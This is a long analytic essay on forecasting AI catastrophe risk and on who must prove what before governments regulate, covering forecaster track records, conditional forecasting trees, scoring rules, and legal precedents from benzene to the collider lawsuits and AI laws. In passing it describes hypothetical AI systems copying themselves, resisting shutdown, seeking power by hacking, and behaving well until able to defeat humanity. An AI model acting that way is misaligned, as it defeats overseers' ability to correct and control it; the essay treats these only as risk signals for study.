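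The forecasters did worse outside the benchmarks. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but it was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure, though Epoch AI doubts that this accounts for the whole error. Only 58% of their 80% ranges for revenue contained the true figure. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

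The people who fear AI were forecasting one year ahead with recent data, while the tournament's participants had made their forecasts before ChatGPT came out, so the comparison doesn't show that people who fear AI are better at forecasting it. Within the survey, those who expected human-level machines after 2030 scored slightly better than those who expected them sooner, but the difference could easily be chance.

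Even an accurate forecast of a benchmark can leave out something important. Harford retells a story about a mainframe maker whose planners carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but hadn't thought seriously about whether customers would get that power from mainframes or from laptops and game consoles.

### Faster progress and greater danger

Someone who underestimated AI progress has not necessarily underestimated the danger. The clearest evidence comes from an eight-week follow-up to the tournament, described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024). By the end, a worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while a sceptical group put it at 0.12%. Yet both groups gave nearly the same chance, 88% and 90% respectively, that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields of mental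 work by 2100.

Suppose, for simplicity, that only powerful AI could cause the catastrophe. Dividing each group's risk estimate by its probability of powerful AI then gives the risk if such an AI arrives, which is about 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the worried group. Dividing medians this way is inexact, but the gap between the groups is far too big for that to matter. If the sceptics became certain that powerful AI was coming, their estimate would rise only from 0.12% to 0.13%.

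The worried group and the sceptics disagreed about how long it would take AI to become far more capable than people in every relevant way, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing everyone would remain hard, and how well society would respond. The worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The worried group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, that AI would cause extinction, a huge fall in population or widespread misery.

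The speed of progress still matters somewhat. The institute's expert panel gave a higher risk for a world of rapid progress than for a slow one, so an expert who learns that progress is rapid should raise her estimate. A forecaster who was badly wrong about speed also has reason to be less confident in her other views about AI, including her estimate of the danger, but the error doesn't show whether that estimate was too low or too high.

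### What a signal should do to an estimate

Forecasters can say in advance how they would respond to an event. Suppose someone puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10%. She gives a 30% chance that by 2030 an AI system will copy itself onto outside computers and resist being shut down, and says this would raise her estimate to 25%. Her present estimate has to be the average of her two possible later ones, weighted by how likely each is:

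10% = 0.3 × 25% + 0.7 × x

So x, her estimate if the signal doesn't appear, must be about 3.6%. If the signal would raise her estimate, its absence must lower it below 10%. The signal couldn't raise her estimate to 50%, because 0.3 × 50% is 15%, which is more than her overall estimate of 10%. It could raise it to at most 33%, and only if she regarded the signal's absence as proof of safety.

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, built a method for finding good signals on this arithmetic. They measured how much uncertainty a signal would remove on average. The uncertainty in a probability p is:

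H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

H, the measure of uncertainty, is greatest at 50% and zero when the answer is known. In the example, H is 0.325 at the forecaster's initial probability of 10%. After the signal, it will be either 0.562 (if her probability rises to 25%) or 0.154 (if it falls to 3.6%), with a weighted average of 0.277. On average, the signal therefore removes about 15% of her uncertainty.

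McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, asked each for plausible events that would change their estimate of the risk of extinction by 2100, and turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters then rated a shortlist of these questions, along with ten popular AI questions from forecasting websites. The interview questions that would be settled by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones.

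One popular question was whether AI would match humans in certain exams before 2040. The superforecasters gave this about a 50% chance, but neither outcome would have changed their estimate of extinction risk much. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss a similar question, to which Metaculus forecasters gave a 96% chance of a yes. They agreed with that forecast but thought the definition was too weak to mean much for policy.

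With only eight people, a single opinion can dominate the results. One superforecaster gave a 0.5% chance that by 2030 AI systems would shut large numbers of people out of things like their bank accounts, elections or the internet, but said this would raise the risk of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. Multiplying 0.5% by 10% gives 0.05%, so half of this person's estimate of extinction risk came from that one event. Learning whether it happened would remove 25% of this person's uncertainty, while the other seven would on average not change their estimates at all. No difference between individual questions was statistically significant.

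A conditional tree combines several signals. Seven superforecasters, whose average estimate of extinction was 0.94%, considered two events:

- A panel of experts concludes that pathogens capable of causing extinction will soon be feasible to make at low cost.
- AI unintentionally kills more than a million people, and the world's response does not noticeably reduce the risk of it happening again.

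They gave a 2.8% chance that both events would happen, in which case their estimate would rise to 6.2%. Two of the seven had roughly quadrupled their estimates of extinction since an earlier survey. Events in between may have changed their minds, or imagining the scenarios may have done so, which would mean that the method alters the beliefs it is supposed to measure.

Another question was whether, by 2050, developers would have to disable or destroy an expensive AI system after it sought power, for example by hacking or infiltrating important systems. The superforecasters gave this a 38% chance and would multiply their estimate of the chance of extinction by 2.4 if it happened. The experts gave it 54% and would multiply theirs by 1.4. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 looks similar, but whether it counts would depend on details such as whether OpenAI's response amounted to disabling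 the system. Forecasts like these are a good starting point for debating what that incident proves, because the forecasters made them three years before it happened.

### When a signal brings two people together

A signal can be very informative to both sides of a dispute without bringing them any closer. Suppose two people both think the signal has a 30% chance of appearing. Each person's current estimate is the average of the estimates they would hold if it appeared and if it didn't, weighted 30% and 70%. The average gap between them afterwards will therefore equal today's gap, unless one of the outcomes would reverse which of them has the higher estimate. They can generally expect the signal to narrow the gap only if they disagree about how likely it is to appear.

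A worried forecaster whose forecast is 20% might give a signal a 60% chance of appearing. She would raise her forecast to 29% if it appeared and lower it to 6.5% if it didn't. A sceptic at 1% might give the same signal a 5% chance, and would move to 15% or 0.26%. The gap between them, now 19 points, would shrink to 14 if the signal appeared and to about 6 if it didn't. Whether the signal appears is therefore a crux in the full sense, which Rosenberg and colleagues call "convergent". They call a question "divergent" if its answer would probably push people's forecasts further apart.

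In eight weeks, the two groups found no crux nearly as good. The best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find by 2030 that an AI system had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 points to 21.5, about 5%. The groups mostly wanted to know different things. The worried group's best questions were about alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and actual cases of AI seeking power.

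Rosenberg and colleagues note that experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament often agreed about AI in the short term while disagreeing about extinction. Because their short-term predictions were often similar, events before 2030 can't do much to settle that disagreement.

One of the most informative questions for each group was whether their own peers would change their minds. Giving weight to peers' views may be sensible, since a trusted colleague who changes her mind has probably learned something. But a group whose members all wait for each other could be slow to respond to the evidence.

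### Whether a record can expose exaggerated risks

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a good record on nearer events is a strong reason to trust a forecaster's warnings about unprecedented technologies, partly because they think nobody could detect a habit of exaggerating rare risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other never reports a probability below 1%. They calculate that, if the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first forecaster would have the better logarithmic score, and about a trillion for the Brier score.

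In that calculation, however, the two forecasters answer different questions, so most of the difference between their scores comes from which questions each one happened to get. In a tournament they can answer the same questions, and whenever the true probability is above 1% they give the same answer and get the same score.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't work out that case. The calculation below is new, and approximate. Let e be the floor, 1% in their example, and let p be the true probability of an event. When p is below e, the better forecaster's expected advantage under the logarithmic score is:

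p ln(p/e) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − e)) ≈ p ln(p/e) + e − p

When p is above e, the advantage is zero. Averaging over all values of p from 0 to 1 gives e²/4 per question. The variance of the advantage is also about e²/4 per question, since nearly all of it comes from the term p ln²(p/e), which averages to that amount. After N questions, the total advantage is expected to be Ne²/4, with a standard deviation of (e/2)√N. To be 95% sure that the total is above zero, the expected advantage must be 1.645 standard deviations:

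Ne²/4 = 1.645 × (e/2)√N

N ≈ 10.8/e²

At a floor of 1%, N is about 108,000, roughly a thousandth of Narayanan and Kapoor's figure. The same method gives about 80,000 for the Brier score, instead of a trillion. Only one question in a hundred helps to tell the forecasters apart, so organisers who asked solely about events with true probabilities below 1% would need roughly 1,000. (The formula assumes a bell curve, which is a rough fit when only about five of the thousand events happen. A more exact count gives about 1,400.)

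Gross exaggeration is easier to catch. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events whose true chance is one in a million. Almost certainly none of them will happen. If the 1% estimates had been right, the chance of seeing none would have been only about 5%.

A long enough record can reveal exaggerated risks, but 38 questions are far too few. Writing a thousand questions about independent rare events would be hard, and people would find answering them tedious. Language models don't get tired, so researchers could realistically run such a test on AI forecasters.

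Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the logarithmic score encourages exaggeration. The score penalises a forecast of zero without limit if the event happens, so they think an unsure forecaster will rationally choose the top of her range. But she does best by giving the average, which is about 5% if she thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10%.

Their doubt that skill at forecasting elections carries over to extinction is much harder to answer. A forecaster who passed the test with a thousand rare events might have learned only how often dams fail and governments fall. She would have shown that she doesn't exaggerate rare risks in general, which is worth knowing. But we would still have to judge whether any of her methods work for extinction by AI, and more questions of the same kind wouldn't settle that.

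### Smaller disasters

The AI models in the institute's Automated AI Risk Outlook also forecast the harm from smaller AI disasters, such as cyberattacks, human-caused epidemics and accidents with misaligned AI. Harford sees this as an advantage, because we can observe smaller losses of money or life, and they "might well tell us something about larger risks".

Readers need to check what counts as a loss. On the Forecasting Research Institute's scale, an event can reach each level of severity through deaths, illness or economic damage, and $220 billion in damage counts the same as 100,000 deaths. A wave of computer crime could therefore reach that level without killing anyone, but it would be weak evidence about an AI that can kill everyone.

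To estimate how often large disasters happen from how often small ones do, a forecaster needs a rule for how much rarer disasters become as they get worse. Suppose AI disasters that kill at least 1,000 people happen once a decade. A disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would be about 830,000 times as large. If disasters ten times as large are ten times as rare, one of that size would happen about once in 8 million years. If they are only about three times as rare (the square root of ten), it would happen about once in 9,000 years, which is a risk of roughly 1% a century. The two estimates differ by a factor of about 900, and it would take many disasters to learn which rule is right.

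Any such rule also assumes that large disasters are bigger versions of small ones. That is true of asteroids but may not be true of AI, because a system that can't defeat humanity might have good reason to behave well until it can.

Carlsmith expects smaller failures before a catastrophe, so ten years of capable AI without any should considerably lower his estimate of the risk. Those years should reassure Soares much less, because he expects little warning. A disaster that killed thousands would be harder to interpret, because it would show that AI can kill on that scale but might also frighten governments into preventing a worse one. We could learn much more from such events if both men wrote down now what they would conclude from them.

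## Who must prove what before governments act

Governments have to decide what to do about a technology while forecasters still disagree about it. How accurate an estimate a government needs depends on the action it is considering.

Suppose a safety measure costs C and removes a share r of the risk of a disaster that would cause a loss of L. If the disaster has a probability of p without the measure, the measure prevents an expected loss of p × r × L. It is worth its cost when:

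p > C ÷ (r × L)

A measure that costs $100 billion and removes 10% of the risk of a $100 trillion loss is worth taking if the probability of that loss is above 1%. This threshold lies between the 2022 tournament's median estimates for extinction by AI, which were 3% from the AI experts and 0.38% from the superforecasters. The measure would prevent an expected loss of $300 billion, three times its cost, using the experts' estimate, but only $38 billion using the superforecasters'.

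If the same measure cost $1 billion, the threshold would be 0.01%, and both groups should support it. At $1 trillion, the threshold would be 10%, and both should oppose it. People who disagree about the risk by a factor of eight can therefore agree about many policies. A better estimate of p is useful only when the threshold lies between their figures.

The share of risk removed, r, is at least as hard to estimate as p. A reader who commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay against using P(doom) in policy pointed out that a government needs to know what its intervention would change. Astronomers can calculate the risk an asteroid would pose if nobody tried to deflect it. AI has no such baseline, because companies already work on controlling their systems to make products people will buy. If the measure removed only 2% of the risk, the threshold would rise to 5%, above both medians. If it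 made a disaster more likely, no value of p could justify it.

A government that gives the two medians equal weight should use their average, 1.69%, and take the $100 billion measure, for an expected net gain of $69 billion. If it could first find out which median was right, it would act only if the answer was 3%, and its expected net gain would be $100 billion. That information would therefore be worth $31 billion, minus the cost of any delay. Real evidence about AI would be worth less because it would leave some uncertainty, but a government might still have reason to pay for it before paying for the measure.

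### Significant risk

The formula doesn't settle who has to establish p, or what happens if nobody can. The US Supreme Court had to decide this in 1980 in a case about benzene, which is found in petrol and causes leukaemia at high exposures. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates American workplaces, had cut the permitted level in air from 10 parts per million to 1.

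In the main opinion in *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute*, Justice John Paul Stevens (1980) explained that OSHA had plenty of evidence that benzene was harmful well above 10 parts per million but little about its effects at or below that level. The agency didn't think it needed such evidence, because its policy was to presume that no amount of a carcinogen is safe and to set the limit as low as industry could manage. It had asked the public to comment on whether 1 part per million was the lowest feasible limit, but not on whether exposure at 10 parts per million was dangerous.

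OSHA estimated that its benzene rule would require employers to spend about $266 million on equipment, plus around $200 million in the first year and $34 million a year after that. About 35,000 workers would breathe less benzene. In one part of the oil refining industry, the cost came to $82,000 for each of 300 workers. The rule did not cover the 795,000 people who worked at petrol stations.

The Court struck down the limit by five votes to four. Stevens and three other justices held that OSHA must first find that a substance poses a significant risk at the existing level. One of the three, Lewis Powell, added that OSHA had failed to meet its burden of proof, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary, *Industrial Union Dept. AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Inst*. William Rehnquist, who cast the fifth vote, thought that Congress had given the Secretary of Labor too little guidance.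 Stevens wrote that a one in a billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water would clearly not be significant, but that a one in a thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing petrol vapour might be. OSHA had to decide where to draw the line between these two risks, which differ by a factor of a million. Stevens's opinion also allowed OSHA to make cautious assumptions where the science was uncertain, in a passage that Johnson quotes in his work on the collider lawsuits. Thurgood Marshall, writing for the four dissenters, objected that the decision made workers bear the burden of medical uncertainty.

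The decision required OSHA to find a significant risk before it could regulate. *The Significant Risk Test and OSHA's Attempts to Regulate Toxic Substances*, a law journal comment, called the decision a major setback for the agency. In 1981 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the law did not also require OSHA to weigh costs against benefits (reprinted as *Court upholds OSHA cotton dust exposure standards*). The U.S. Department of Justice later told the Court that the Secretary of Labor had found too little evidence of a significant risk in the cottonseed industry in 1985, even though medical experts unanimously recommended monitoring the workers' health.

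When OSHA returned to benzene, it estimated that about 95 of every 1,000 workers exposed to 10 parts per million throughout their working lives would die of leukaemia as a result, compared with about 10 at 1 part per million. In 1987 it again set the limit at 1 part per million. The D.C. Circuit had already said in *In re United Steelworkers of America*, a case unions had brought in the meantime, that benzene's significant health risks were undisputed.

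So the agency had been right about the limit, and its risk estimate was far above the level Stevens had suggested might be significant. Requiring a number produced a much better argument, but it took seven years. An earlier survey of one industry found that only 7 of 496 exposed employees had breathed more than 5 parts per million, which suggests that few workers were exposed to anything like 10 in that time. OSHA could eventually calculate the risk because factories had been exposing people to benzene for decades and epidemiologists could count the deaths. A regulator who had to show a significant risk of human extinction would have no past cases from which to calculate it.

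### Precaution and false alarms

The precautionary principle makes it easier to act on a warning. In the version governments adopted in Rio de Janeiro in 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Stronger versions require whoever introduces a technology to prove it is safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that a strong version would forbid everything, including the precautions. Banning a drug because of its possible side effects, for example, leaves patients at risk from the disease.

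Critics also blame the principle for expensive false alarms. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined this charge in *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*, a 2013 European Environment Agency report. They collected 88 cases that somebody had called false alarms and accepted only four as false alarms: swine flu in the United States in 1976, the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation, and the maize disease Southern corn leaf blight. In most of the other cases, the risk was real, scientists had not yet settled the question, or no government had ever acted on the warning.

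The four false alarms that Hansen and Tickner found among 88 cases don't show how often warnings turn out to be false, because the cases weren't a random sample of warnings. They came from people who were complaining about excessive regulation, so false alarms that nobody complained about were left out. Hansen and Tickner also counted a case as a false alarm only if the evidence showed that the danger was not real, so unsettled cases counted in favour of precaution. The review is better evidence about the critics, because they had every reason to choose convincing examples and most of their examples were unconvincing.

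A false alarm isn't necessarily a mistake either. If a measure is worth taking whenever the risk is above 1%, a government that takes it in a hundred cases with a risk of 1.5% should expect about 98 or 99 of the feared disasters never to happen, whether or not the measure works. It would still have decided correctly each time. To judge the decision, we need to know what probability the government had in mind, and in the best-documented of the four false alarms it had none.

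### Swine flu and Alexander's question

Early in 1976, soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey caught a strain of flu that resembled the virus of 1918, and one of them died. In March a panel of scientists advised the government to prepare for a pandemic, and President Gerald Ford announced that every American should be vaccinated. The next administration's health secretary asked Richard Neustadt, a political scientist, and Harvey Fineberg, a physician, to write *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), which reconstructs the decision.

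The scientists thought a pandemic was possible, but nobody pressed them to say how likely it was. Their private estimates seem to have ranged from about 2% to 20%. The officials who briefed Ford passed on phrases such as "strong possibility", which could mean 2% or 20%.

Russell Alexander, a panel member and professor of public health at the University of Washington, wanted to be cautious about injecting 200 million people. He asked what evidence should make the government stop preparing to vaccinate everyone and store the vaccine instead, but got no answer. Neustadt and Fineberg thought his colleagues should have responded by specifying how far the virus would have to spread, by when, and how ill it would have to make people. Doing so would also have separated the decision to manufacture a vaccine from the decision to use it, only the first of which was urgent in March.

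No outbreak followed during the summer, but vaccination still began in October and reached more than 40 million people. The pandemic never came. Officials suspended vaccination in December because some recipients had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis. The vaccine caused roughly one extra case per 100,000 recipients.

Asking for a probability might not have changed the decision in March. If one in twenty people with the paralysis died, vaccinating 200 million people would kill about 100. If a pandemic would kill 70,000 Americans, roughly the usual figure for 1957, and the vaccine would prevent half of those deaths, a 2% chance of a pandemic would justify the programme, because it would save 700 lives on average. Expected deaths from the vaccine would equal expected lives saved at a probability of about 0.3%. If the quiet summer had lowered the estimate to 0.2%, vaccination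 would have been expected to kill more people than it saved, and the stored vaccine would still have been available if the virus came back.

This calculation uses a side effect that nobody foresaw in March. Supporters of the plan also had a serious argument against storing the vaccine: flu might spread faster than anyone could distribute the doses. But a panel that tried to answer Alexander would have had to estimate that speed, and would have known in October what it was waiting for.

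### The collider in court

People who feared that the Large Hadron Collider would create a black hole asked judges to stop it. Johnson describes how courts avoided the question. A Swiss court dismissed one suit because a treaty protects CERN from legal action there. The European Court of Human Rights sent a short email refusing to order a halt, without giving reasons. In Hawaii, Judge Helen Gillmor ruled that the United States was too little involved in the project for an American environmental law to apply, though she wrote that the debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists".

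Johnson then considers what an American judge could have done with the case. In 1946 a federal appeals court ruled against a coal mine that might have caused a landslide onto a railway, and declared that a court "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds". Taken literally, that would stop any experiment that somebody could imagine killing people. For a temporary halt, some courts ask only whether the case raises serious questions and whether the plaintiff has much more to lose than the defendant. The end of the world would be far worse than a delay in physics, so the ruling would depend on whether a judge who can't check the physics thought the questions were serious.

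Experts would help less than usual. The Supreme Court has told judges to consider whether an expert's theory can be tested, but the only conclusive test of this theory would destroy the court. Nearly all the qualified witnesses also have a personal stake, because they fear for either their careers or their lives.

A judge might instead compare the burden of a precaution with the expected loss from going without it. Under a rule from Judge Learned Hand, which American courts sometimes use, a precaution is reasonable if its burden is less than the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss. This is the decision threshold for a precaution that removes all of the risk. Richard Posner, a judge and legal scholar, made a similar calculation for the earlier collider at Brookhaven. He valued human extinction at $600 trillion, or about $500 trillion after discounting, and put the probability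 that the collider would cause it at one in a million over ten years. The collider's scientific benefits exceeded its costs by $400 million, less than the expected loss of $500 million, so it did not seem worth running.

Posner had admitted that he made up his figure for the benefits, $250 million a year. Johnson replaced it with $350 million, lowered the value of a life from $50,000 to $35,000, and got a net gain of $1.1 billion. Johnson seems to have forgotten that Posner doubled the total to allow for future generations. With the doubling, the gain is about $950 million, so Johnson's point still holds. Most of the change comes from raising the invented benefits rather than from lowering the value of a life.

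Johnson also shows how large the estimated loss can become. If every year of human life is worth $129,000, and a population of six billion would otherwise survive on Earth for another five billion years, extinction costs $3.87 septillion (a septillion has 24 zeros). At that value, an extinction probability of about one in ten quadrillion would have been enough to offset Brookhaven's $400 million. No safety argument could meet such a standard, because the chance of a mistake in the argument would be far larger.

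Johnson recommends that judges look at the people and the argument instead. They should ask whether the underlying theory is new or changing fast, whether the work may contain errors, whether the scientists' culture makes them too ready to believe their work is safe, and whether anyone stands to gain from the answer. In his later chapter, he adds that a judge should compare what physicists say about safety with what they say about the same theories elsewhere. He reports that CERN told its officials to describe the probability of disaster as zero rather than very small. When the astronomer Martin Rees put the risk at no more than one in 50 million, John Ellis of CERN got him to say that he had never made an estimate. Avoiding numbers protected CERN from calculations like Posner's but also gave outsiders less to check.

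These are sensible questions for deciding how far to trust a safety report, but a judge can't use them to work out how likely a disaster is if the report is wrong. Ord and colleagues' formula had the same gap. Johnson is agnostic about whether anyone should have stopped the collider.

A German court came closest to setting a rule. A German woman living in Zurich feared the Earth might have less than five years left and wanted her government to make CERN stay within energies older colliders had already reached. The higher administrative court in Münster rejected her case, relying on CERN's safety reports, according to Live Science's *Atom Smasher Won't Create Planet-Eating Black Hole, Court Says*. She then went to the Federal Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht, 2010), which rejected her complaint but explained what duty the state had to her.

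The court reasoned that the greater the possible harm, the lower the probability at which the state must act. If a scientific project could bring about an apocalypse, current science must practically exclude that outcome. But a complainant must first show coherently that a danger exists. Pointing out that nobody has disproved a warning isn't enough, because the authorities would then be unable to tell relevant warnings from "irrelevant hypothetical prophecies". The complainant did not meet that standard. *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010) reports that she could not give "a coherent account of how her fears would come about".

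The court's first principle matches the decision threshold, which falls as L rises. Its second sets a manageable burden for the person giving the warning, who must supply a mechanism that experts can examine, but not a probability. The authorities must then investigate, though their investigation may not be very independent. The judges held that weighing the science was the government's job, and the government had relied on the prevailing view among physicists, many of whom had an interest in the collider.

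Under the same two principles, an AI company would find it much harder than CERN did to show that science was on its side. Carlsmith's premises give a coherent account of how a catastrophe would come about, whatever one thinks of his numbers. Scientists discuss them seriously, and no company has practically ruled out the outcome. A court could still distinguish AI from the CERN case, because the German ruling was about a research project that the state itself supported.

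### The dispute over evidence for AI policy

Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict AI. A liberal state, they argue, should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If a government banned the release of AI models that anyone can download and modify, companies and researchers would lose something valuable, and they could fairly ask why. An official who answered "the experts say 3%" would have to explain where the 3% came from, and Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can. Because high estimates are being used to justify restrictions, they consider it more important to look for reasons the estimates may be too high than reasons they may be too low.

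They also distrust calculations in which an enormous loss outweighs any doubt about its probability. They compare such calculations to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal punishment outweighs any earthly sacrifice. The worry is reasonable given Johnson's septillions, but it applies less to a calculation that uses a loss of $100 trillion and a probability of a few per cent.

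A reader asked how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably make matters worse if nobody can estimate the risk. They recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. The reader agreed, but suggested that policies should also do some good if the risk is high.

Requiring a measure to be worth its cost even if the risk is negligible is a strict test, because the measure must then have other benefits that justify the cost. Better computer security would pass because it also stops ordinary criminals, but a fire extinguisher would fail because it is useless in a house that never catches fire. A government that applied this test to everything would never buy protection that helps only in a rare disaster, however cheap it was.

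Uncertainty about p doesn't by itself favour either side, because the threshold test uses only the average of the probabilities one considers possible. But this doesn't answer Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that, to be legitimate, a state needs better reasons for coercing people than for leaving them alone. A critic can accept that and reply that if a company's product might kill people who never agreed to the risk, those people can also reasonably reject the company's belief that it is safe. The dispute is then about which side is imposing something on the other, and a more accurate probability of extinction would only partly resolve it.

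In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), the computer scientists Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell object to the demand for evidence on different grounds. They agree that good policy needs evidence, but AI companies hold much of it and decide what to study and publish. A government that refuses to regulate until it has proof may also fail to pass the laws that would let it gather evidence. Casper and colleagues point to the tobacco industry in the 1960s and the oil industry in the 1980s, which called for more research to delay regulation.

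"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" proposes starting with rules designed to produce evidence. It lists 15 goals, including registering advanced models, having outsiders assess the risks, reporting incidents and protecting employees who speak out. Most of these would let a company build what it likes as long as it told the government.

The history of tobacco shows that an industry can demand evidence dishonestly, but others may demand it in good faith. Narayanan and Kapoor are university researchers, and they too want governments to respond faster to new evidence. The two sides disagree less about what to do first than about how great the danger is. In the earlier example, knowing which median was right was worth up to $31 billion. A reporting law that cost $1 billion would be worth passing if it had more than about a 3% chance of revealing the answer before the decision had to be made.

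Reporting probably could not reveal that much. Incident reports and outside tests can show what present systems do, but worried and sceptical forecasters who spent eight weeks looking for questions that might resolve their disagreement expected even a finding of dangerous abilities to narrow it only slightly. Reporting rules are more likely to settle smaller questions, such as whether companies follow their own safety procedures. Those answers would also be useful, and without such rules a government would have to rely on what the companies chose to tell it.

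### What the law now asks of developers

Lawmakers in Europe and California have begun to require some of this evidence. The European Union's AI Act obliges companies with the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include large-scale harm to public health and safety. A voluntary code of practice sets out how to comply. Under its Measure 3.3, companies that sign the code promise to model each systemic risk they identify, using methods that are at least "state of the art". Under a separate measure, they also promise to estimate how likely and severe the harm would be.

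As Jackson and colleagues point out, the code doesn't specify which methods are state of the art, and specialists have not agreed. It also doesn't require numerical estimates. One company could build a simulation like SaferAI's, with a range for every factor, while another rated the same risk "low" on a chart. Both could claim to have estimated the risk, but a regulator would have trouble comparing the results.

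California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and summarise their assessments when they release a new model. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Only certain kinds of incident count, including those where a model helps someone make biological weapons or escapes its developer's control.

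SB 53 specifies the size of the harm but not its probability. "Foreseeable and material" could describe a chance of one in ten or one in ten thousand. The law does not prescribe a way to estimate that chance or set a level above which a company may not release its model. The European code goes a little further. A company that signs it must decide in advance what risk is acceptable, justify that choice and hold back if the risk is too great, though the company itself writes the first version of the standard.

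The burden of proof therefore falls partly on the developer, who has to produce an argument, and partly on the regulator, who has to show that the argument isn't good enough. After the Benzene decision, OSHA knew that it had to find a significant risk and that a one-in-a-thousand risk might count as significant. A European official who receives a company's risk model has no comparable figure. If the company reports a 0.5% chance of a disaster that kills thousands, the official can object to the method or the evidence, but nothing in the code settles whether 0.5% is too high.
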